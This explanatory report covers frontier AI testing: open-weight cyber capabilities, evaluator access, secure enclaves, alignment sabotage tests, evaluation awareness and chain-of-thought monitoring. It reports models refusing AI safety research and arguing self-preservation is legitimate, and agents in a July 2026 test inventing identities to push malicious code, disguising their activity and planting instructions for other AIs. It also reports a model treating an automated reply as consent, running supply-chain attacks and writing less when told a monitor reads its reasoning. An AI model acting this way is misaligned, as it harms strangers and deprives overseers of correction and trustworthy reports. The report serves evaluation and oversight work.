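In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. It took over the simulated network in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. CAISI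 (2026) calls these results preliminary, and the company's hosting arrangements restricted which tests the institutes could run.

CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro rests on a broader method, which it borrowed from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

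so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, in cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then converted ability to a points scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 about 93%. That is a large difference for a task of medium difficulty. These estimates assume that one number can describe a system's ability in everything from mathematics to hacking.

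CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in American companies looking good. It chose its tests before seeing the results, which offers some protection against bias. It has also reported favourable findings about Chinese models. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models, and it later found that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. AISI found a larger cost difference when it compared V4 Pro with more expensive models. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about seventy attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, and may accept a weaker model for that reason.

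### Whether open weights help safety

Supporters of open weights can point out that outside researchers rely on them to study models from the inside. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluators had tried full white-box testing on a closed model. Researchers had developed and proved those methods on open models. Without open weights, the public would lack most of what it knows about examining a model from the inside, and companies would be left to check themselves. Open models also let a hospital or a security team study sensitive files without sending them to a supplier.

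Opponents accept most of this but argue that publishing the weights researchers need to study how safeguards fail also gives criminals what they need to remove those safeguards. The research may eventually produce better safeguards, but nobody can add them to the copies already in circulation.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a particular release adds to what is already available. A release makes little difference if people can already download an equally capable model, but a lot if it is the first open model that can take over a corporate network. Comparing a release with existing open models is a sensible way to judge it individually, but can mislead over a series of releases, because each new model looks like a small improvement on the last.

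The value of the delay also depends on whether defenders can use it. In cyber security they probably can, at least partly, since a software company with early access to a strong closed model can find and repair flaws in its products before attackers have anything similar. Four months is short, though, for a hospital running old equipment. Defences against biological weapons have no equivalent of a software update, so the same delay would help less.

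The argument for publishing weights seems strong for models well behind the frontier, where the research benefit is large and the added danger is small. It is weaker for models close to having abilities that no downloadable model yet has. Governments have limited control over which weights are published. The leading open models that AISI and CAISI tested all came from Chinese companies, so the most practical response for Britain or the United States may be to test new releases quickly and warn defenders.

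### What companies disclose

A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems.

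The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM led with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney had 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight without, but the five were split. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Closed companies can be just as reticent about basic facts. Google and OpenAI, among others, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design.

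None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. CAISI would have needed this information to explain DeepSeek's results, and its absence also leaves every other company's published scores in doubt.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025. Roughly half of that drop comes from four low-scoring companies, out of 13, that were first included in 2025 (DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, xAI and Midjourney 14 each). Without them, the 2025 average is about 49. Wan and colleagues also rewrote the indicators that year and made several of them harder, so a company could disclose exactly as much as before and still lose points.

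Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and a few stricter questions would not easily explain drops that large. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also records that 30% of the companies its team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

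Like a high score for a company's safety framework, a high mark here does not prove that a model is safe. IBM's models are not at the frontier, and a company could describe poor safety tests in great detail. Still, outsiders can criticise poor tests only if they know what the tests were. Where companies have no commercial reason to disclose more, as with training data, probably only a law would make them do so.

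### What inspectors can see

Some information is too sensitive to publish but safe enough to show to a few people. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs cannot audit it rigorously. The January 2026 paper on external access, which Casper co-wrote, turns that argument into a scale running from no access to white-box access.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can detect | What they are likely to miss |
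|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product | Faults that get past the product's filters | Anything in time to affect the release |
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Many dangerous capabilities, jailbreaks and some harmful tendencies | Rare behaviour and backdoors |
| Grey-box | Also see the probability of each output and some internal values, and train the model on their own data | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and more exact rates of behaviour | Faults that show only in the full internal computations |
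| White-box | Also read and change all internal values and design their own training methods | Some harmful behaviour that no tested prompt triggers | Whatever current methods can't interpret |

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase. Backdoors show the weakness of black-box testing, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger could ask a million questions and never see the behaviour.

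Rare behaviour without a trigger is a matter of numbers. If a model does something harmful with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability p in each run, a tester needs about 3/p runs. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, that means about 300,000 runs, or 300,000 hours of running time for an agent that takes an hour over each one.

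With grey-box access, testers can sometimes calculate the probability of an answer instead of running the model repeatedly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a forbidden command consists of four tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, the model will produce it with a probability of 0.00001, or one in 100,000. This works only for wordings that the tester thought to check. An agent can do the same damage with many different commands, so the calculation helps most with short answers.

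Testers with grey-box access can also train the model on a small set of their own examples. If it then does well at a task it had been failing, it probably already had the ability, and the earlier score was too low. White-box access adds the gradients, which show how each internal value would have to change to make a harmful answer more likely. Testers can use them to guide the search for weak points instead of guessing at prompts. The later section on checking alignment from the inside covers how much these methods find in practice.

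Charnock and colleagues match these kinds of access to the EU's code of practice, under which developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code doesn't define. They read black-box access with a few extras as the minimum, grey-box access as the state of the art, and white-box access as going beyond it. Their reading doesn't bind the European Commission. They think companies could offer grey-box access today without much security risk, which seems right, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each offered parts of it before.

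### Documents, staff and time

Access to a model is much more useful with documentation from the developer. If a model fails to answer a question about viruses, the tester may want to know whether the developer removed virology from the training data, told the model in its standing instructions to avoid the subject, or put a filter in front of it. The difference matters for safety because a user might bypass the filter but couldn't easily restore the missing knowledge.

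Companies can share such information in varying detail. A company might confirm that nothing in its own test results contradicts the outsiders' conclusions, as OpenAI did for METR. It might describe its methods and margins of error, or hand over complete reports and transcripts. An inspector would need the complete reports to discover that the company had tested the model with its safeguards on and reported the reassuring result. Conversations with staff can also help, since an engineer may know why a test was dropped when no document records the reason. The January paper has no separate category for interviews, which are a larger part of the embedded assessments now starting at AI companies.

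Outside testers often get too little time to use the access they are given. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 AISI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a week, testers can run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but they usually can't design a new test for odd behaviour they notice, or repeat a failed test to see whether their own software was at fault.

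Longer access may require the company to delay a release and assign staff to help the testers. The model may also change during the month, so that the version the testers finish with isn't the one the public gets. A short recheck of the final version would partly address this problem. Five days of white-box access would be a poor compromise, because the deeper methods take longer to set up.

Testers need a model both with and without its safeguards to measure how much the safeguards hold back. When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, they had the safeguards on the closed models switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given both institutes several versions of their filters, details of how the filters work and lists of known weaknesses. This material is highly sensitive because a dishonest tester could use an unprotected model to plan an attack, and a stolen list of weaknesses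 would be nearly as useful to a criminal as the model itself.

### Examining weights without copying them

Companies worry most about losing the weights, because a thief with a copy has the whole product. The simplest protection is to keep the weights on the company's servers and let testers query the model through an interface that returns internal values as well as answers. Another is to have testers work in a secured room at the company. Both methods keep the weights in place, but the company may be able to see the tests. If the test questions then end up in training data, the next model's score on them will be of little use.

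Secure enclaves are meant to protect both the company's weights and the tester's questions. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip's maker builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a key for signing messages. When the enclave starts, it computes a short fingerprint of every piece of software it loads and signs the result. The company and the tester each compare the fingerprints with those of software they have agreed to trust. If they match, the company sends in its weights and the tester sends in its questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

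OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, tried the idea in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own model, and five rows of public data in place of AISI's secret questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial took 28 minutes. The computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

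In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an American institute that promotes outside auditing of AI, tested the model on unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the weights and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers.

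Both sides still have to trust somebody. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that the protection fails if the chip maker and the cloud provider work together against a user, and that outsiders can't inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the testers' protection from Google depended heavily on the chip makers.

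The signed fingerprints show which software ran, but a tester would still need a way to confirm that the weights inside the enclave were the ones the company sells to customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists methods for recognising a model from its outputs as a research priority because their limits are poorly understood.

Model size is another obstacle. The encryption slows a chip by less than 5%, but the largest models run on many chips at once, and the researchers behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* concluded in January that the technique needed to be much more efficient to suit frontier models. A test in August succeeded, but it used a small model, so it doesn't show whether the technique is efficient enough for frontier models.

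An enclave works well for a fixed test, where both sides can approve the program beforehand and the tester needs only the results. In principle, a tester could also submit a program that examines the model's internal values and returns a summary. But white-box research tends to involve following up one strange result after another, and both sides would have to approve each new program. A secured room at the company is likely to remain more practical for such research for some time.

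In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop tests that keep models, data and questions confidential, including when they are secret for national security reasons. CAISI (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards, so companies will remain free to refuse these tests even if they become cheap and reliable.

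## Checking alignment by testing behaviour

An alignment evaluation measures what a model does when it could do otherwise, so testers have to make an unwanted action possible without asking the model to take it. If the action is too difficult, a weak model will look well behaved because it can't carry it out.

Usually the model does nothing bad in these tests, and that result is hard to interpret. The model may be trustworthy, but it may also have missed the opportunity to misbehave or detected the test.

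### How testers build an evaluation

AI companies use models to help study and correct other models. A misaligned model could deliberately do this work badly and leave faults in the next model uncorrected. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI looked for such sabotage in four models: GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic.

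Testers first have to decide what counts as the unwanted behaviour. This is hard for sabotage, since a model can also do poor work by mistake. For each scenario, AISI therefore described what good and poor work would look like and how a model might sabotage the work.

Testers next need a situation that permits the behaviour. AISI cast each model as a research assistant inside a frontier AI company and varied four things. The purpose of the research might be to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, or to make it better at mathematics. The assistant's job might be to write training examples, summarise experiments or choose a monitoring system. The research might concern a different model or the assistant itself, which would give the assistant a motive to interfere. The assistant worked either alone or with a user. Changing one of these at a time helps to show what drives the behaviour.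 If a model sabotaged changes to itself but made the same changes to another model properly, self-preservation would be a reasonable explanation.

The model also needs tools, because it can't sabotage files unless it can edit them. AISI gave it a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after studying the requests that the real program sends to Anthropic's servers. Testers then run the scenarios many times, since a model's behaviour varies between runs.

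Finally, testers review the records, usually by having another model grade them against written criteria and then reading some themselves. In AISI's study, the grading model flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the tested model had a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal.

### Inspect, Petri and models that grade models

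AISI released Inspect, its software for testing language models, in April 2024 and made the code public. Inspect handles the routine parts of an evaluation, such as sending prompts, letting the model use tools, holding multi-turn conversations and having another model grade the result. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for isolating agents while they run, and two programs, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help people work through long records. Another institute can use these tools to repeat a published test without building its own system. The software doesn't supply a convincing situation, though, and writing one by hand takes time.

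Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates much of that work. The tester describes a scenario, and an auditing model acts it out by writing the standing instructions for the model under test, playing the user, and making up the result of every command. If the model deletes a file, the auditor replies as though the file were gone. The auditor can also rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try something else, which it often does when the model refuses or remarks that this looks like a test.

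Rewinding makes the results harder to count. Suppose a model says it suspects a test in the first conversation, refuses in the second and does the work in the third. The rate of suspicion is 0% if testers count only the last conversation, 100% if they count a suspicion in any conversation, and 33% if they average over all three. Souly and colleagues keep these measures separate, and anyone comparing two studies needs to check which measure each used.

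The auditing model also makes mistakes. With too little guidance, it gave the models being tested suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results, or played an unconvincing user. AISI had told it to find misalignment, and it was sometimes overzealous, turning harmless tasks into objectionable ones. In one case it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving students' homework instead of teaching them, which some models refused to do. A high refusal rate may therefore reflect the auditor's choices more than the tested model's. When AISI removed the instruction to find misalignment, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the early Opus 4.5.

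People can check the grading model's false alarms by reading the runs it flags, but this can't reveal the sabotage it misses, which is more worrying. To measure how much a grader misses, testers need records they know contain sabotage, and AISI had no confirmed cases. An auditing game, in which one team hides a flaw and another looks for it, is one way round this problem.

### Refusals, and what rivals found

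AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models, but it found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. Some of their responses contained arguments that a model's self-preservation was legitimate in certain circumstances, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing at their own discretion. Others contained objections to the model taking part in its own training without proper human oversight. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

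An open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage, because the researchers know the model hasn't done the work and can give it to someone else. But it can still be a problem, because if a company relies on models to make their successors easier to correct, the models' objections will affect which research gets done. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help AISI's staff with one of their own projects until a researcher added a file explaining why the work was important, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

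The absence of sabotage is only partly reassuring because, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of getting away with it, or after a trigger the testers hadn't tried. AISI later ran its sabotage tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. AISI again found no sabotage, and this time very few refusals, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model to describe its testing.

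Companies can also test each other's models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They tested for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help with misuse, and published their results together on 27 August. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* mainly covers misuse, where Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more permissive than expected towards clearly harmful requests.

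That finding was useful, but it was mainly about safeguards, because someone had asked for the harmful behaviour. The exchange was a good idea because a rival has little reason to test a model leniently, and the developer is less likely to have trained the model on a rival's tests. A rival may have a reason to be harsh, but a company whose own models are being tested at the same time has some incentive to be fair. A government institute can do the same testing without competing with any developer.

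### Whether the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

The easiest way to measure whether models are aware of being tested is to look for remarks about it. AISI had a model scan the answers and any visible reasoning for mentions of testing, and people checked what it flagged. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Such remarks don't prove that a model believed it was in a test, because the models often raised the possibility and then carried on as though the job were real. The absence of remarks doesn't prove much either. For example, GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI couldn't see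 its reasoning.

Testers can also ask a model directly to tell a test from real use. AISI showed models two records, one from a test and one from its own staff's ordinary use of Claude Code, and asked which was the test. A model that guesses will be right half the time. To find out whether the simulation itself revealed the test, AISI reran tasks from the staff's sessions in its simulation. Most models then did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. The simulation was evidently fairly convincing when the task was ordinary.

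The sabotage scenarios were much easier to spot. Models often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive or that a lot was at stake, which is true of most situations where sabotage would matter. AISI reasonably argues that a model given the same task by a company in real use would probably be suspicious too, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. This holds only if real tasks resemble the test ones, and it doesn't cover clues that exist only in the test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent called OpenClaw, running in a sandbox on AISI's research platform, had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

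GPT-6 Astra often showed awareness of being tested. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version and found that it mentioned testing in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In OpenAI's simulation of office coding work, the rate was 9.6%, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly with AISI's. Newer models don't always show more awareness, as the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5.

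Some arithmetic shows how much this could distort a result. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, r its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and u its rate when it takes the situation to be real. Then

observed rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If it recognised the test in 50.6% of runs and always behaved well when it did, so that r is zero, the rate in situations it took to be real would be 0.17% / 0.494, or about 0.34%, only double the observed rate. But if Astra also recognised the test in other runs without mentioning it, and a was really 99%, the rate would be 17%. Apollo concluded that, with so much test awareness and so little time, low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

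A simple remedy is to discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. OpenAI tried this with its coding simulation, in which Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. After OpenAI removed every case in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer flags, so those cases don't explain its better score. But discarding runs can't make a model believe that a simulated situation is real, and it leaves in any runs where the model recognised the test without saying so. A stronger experiment would suppress the recognition inside the model and test whether its behaviour got worse, which requires access to the model's internal numerical values.

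Most of the other remedies try to make tests more realistic. When Sonnet 4.5 compared AISI's imitation of Claude Code with the standard version of Petri, it judged AISI's to be less like a test 74% of the time. Every model that AISI tested in both versions also mentioned testing less often in AISI's. The models still didn't commit sabotage, which makes the result a little more convincing.

OpenAI went further by using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last step, then had both Astra and Sol produce that step afresh while another model simulated the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. To check realism, OpenAI asked Sol to tell Astra's simulated records from the originals. Sol mistook the simulated record for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.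 This method is probably the best guide to everyday behaviour, because the tasks come from everyday work. It is less useful for high-stakes situations that seldom appear in past records, and an outside institute could use it only if the company shared its logs.

Checking alignment this way becomes harder if models stop writing down what they notice. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately less. Transformer reports that AISI found Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour without writing anything down. Those problems were roughly ten times longer than the ones Sol could solve that way. A model with that ability could presumably recognise a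 test without saying so, so a fall in how often models mention being tested might mean only that the measurement had stopped working.

### Tests on the live internet

Real surroundings are the most convincing, but mistakes there affect real people. AISI found this out in July 2026 while comparing two simulated networks as tests of hacking ability, not alignment. The comparison used seven models in 122 runs. To give the agents the resources of a human attacker, AISI let them use the internet and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

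In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious as an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to people and planted instructions meant to mislead other AI systems. One agent left offers of help for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts and materials.

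AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But it accepts that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such actions in their 44 runs combined. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and some later agents built on what it had left, so nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers. The five models that took no such actions may also have been less capable, and only a capable model gets far with an attack like this.

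The set-up partly explains the agents' misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the agent's limits. OpenAI notes that the instructions identified which networks the agents could attack and ruled out several other systems, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Still, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and a human security tester wouldn't normally need a written rule against tricking strangers into running malicious code.

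Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* treats the episode as one of several that point to a problem of control. The episode was also a failure of supervision, because AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and the alert came from its general security systems. AISI says it didn't anticipate the extent of the behaviour, but it had already reported, in a post on 21 July, that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

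AISI has since promised to monitor such tests live, to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way, and to require a positive reason for giving them internet access. It later tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated network with the internet off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that another set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Testers will keep making such mistakes, but because the internet was off, this one affected only the quality of the result.

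### GPT-6 Astra and the 29.2%

A simulated internet lets testers study the same behaviour without endangering anyone. For Astra, AISI built a new evaluation based on recent cases of models attacking real software projects. It placed the model in a difficult cyber test where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models, running on an internal version of Petri built for Inspect, simulated everything the agent did online.

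AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that the real target depends on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. As in July, the developer's classifiers were off.

The 29.2% attack rate comes from a situation that AISI designed to elicit attacks, so it is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks in ordinary use, where the tasks are different and the classifiers are on. The developers whom Astra deceived were also simulated, so the result does not show that the attacks would have worked against real projects.

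The figure also combines willingness with skill, so a more capable model could score higher without being more willing. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

The rate depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. That is well below 29.2%, so the two figures probably come from different scenarios or settings. When AISI made the limits explicit, Astra misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The headline "despite being told not to" therefore applies to those two runs, not to the 29.2%. Even 0.4% is uncomfortably high for a model that many people will use, and users often don't state such limits.

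Astra often asked for permission before acting, which neither of the older OpenAI models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval and went ahead, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was an improvement, but it is of little use if the agent treats an automatic message as consent. A company whose staff are asleep when the agent asks would be in much the same position as AISI's simulated user.

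Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. In the sabotage tests, the concern was that a model would behave better once it recognised a test. Here it might behave worse, because attacking a simulated project harms nobody. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, the 29.2% figure greatly overstates the danger.

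However, models can be wrong about whether their surroundings are real. Anthropic found four incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The evidence is mixed on whether the agents in AISI's July runs thought they were in a test. A model that attacks whenever it believes its surroundings are fake will attack real systems if that belief is wrong.

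OpenAI's own tests gave a much better impression of Astra. The table sets some of them beside the outside results.

| Unwanted behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned cyber task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working round a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions from other agents | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
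| Causing unintended harm in office tasks, with rules on when to ask | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsifying data in a research task | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol in every test except AISI's. The contrast with AISI's result is sharpest in OpenAI's planted-target test, because both tests gave the model a very hard cyber task and a tempting way to go beyond it. OpenAI built the planted-target test after the Hugging Face attack. It says it did not create training tasks to match the test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general. OpenAI wrote the test of warnings only after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have trained on it.

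Training may have taught Astra to avoid attacking nearby systems without teaching it to avoid attacking strangers' software. Astra's greater skill, or its suspicion that the internet was fake, could also explain some of the difference. The results don't establish which explanation is right, but they show how much a model's apparent alignment can depend on who designs the test. If OpenAI had published only its own results, Astra would have looked better than its predecessor in almost every respect.

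AISI could write its test because it knew what had gone wrong in earlier incidents. It says that finding failures no previous model has shown is an urgent and unsolved technical problem. In July it came across such a failure only because agents in a test of something else were interacting with real people and could deceive them.

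## Checking alignment from the inside, and testing the checks

A model with good aims and a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching may give identical answers in a test. How much an evaluator learns from a pass depends on how much likelier a well-meaning model is to pass than a merely cautious one:

odds of good aims after a pass = odds before × P(pass | good aims) / P(pass | good only when watched)

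If both models always pass, the fraction equals one and the odds don't change, however many tests the evaluator runs.

Testing works better when the cautious model sometimes fails to notice a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of test runs and misbehaves in half of the rest. It then misbehaves in 5% of runs, and its chance of getting through 100 independent runs without misbehaving is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If it recognises 99.9% of test runs instead, the chance is about 95%. A hundred clean runs would therefore be strong evidence against the first kind of model, but very weak evidence against the second.

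Evaluators therefore look for evidence beyond behaviour. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and examine the numbers inside the network as it works.

### Reading the chain of thought

People sometimes read a model's chain of thought, usually after something has gone wrong, but other models do most of the reading. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra receives the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. When OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on past coding tasks, its monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen this grade only in false alarms and staged tests.

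The reasoning is most useful when the action is ambiguous. A log of actions is enough to show misconduct when an agent deletes a company's files, but when it designs a poor experiment, the log may not show whether it made a mistake or did bad work on purpose.

A model's written reasoning could still be a plausible story that has little to do with why it acted. OpenAI checks for this with a set of experiments its researchers published in 2025. In some, testers add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes, then use a monitor to judge from the chain of thought whether the hint made the difference. Others use mathematics problems with only a few possible solutions, so testers know roughly which steps the model must have taken. The set also includes coding tasks in which testers can establish independently whether the model cheated.

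The score for these experiments combines two rates:

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases. One that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72.

Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. The chain of thought therefore contains information about why a model acted, though not necessarily all of it. The best reason to expect this is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, much as people need paper for long division. When a model can solve a problem without writing, it doesn't need to include its reasoning in the text.

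### Why developers try not to train on it

A developer that finds reasoning that reveals bad behaviour might be tempted to penalise that reasoning during training. The model could then earn more reward either by stopping the behaviour or by no longer mentioning it.

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and admits it in its reasoning in 80 of those 100. The company penalises the admissions, and its monitor then finds only five. The agent may now cheat about six times and admit it at the same rate as before, or it may still cheat 100 times but rarely admit it. The company can't tell which from the monitor's figures, and by penalising the admissions it has made the monitor less reliable.

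In 2025, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Anthropic's configuration error with its models' working notes shows that good intentions may not be enough to preserve this monitoring. Training that rewards only the final answer could also change how a model reasons, since the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

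### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful to monitors than that of earlier models. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. It often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When Astra wrote more, much of the gap with Sol closed.

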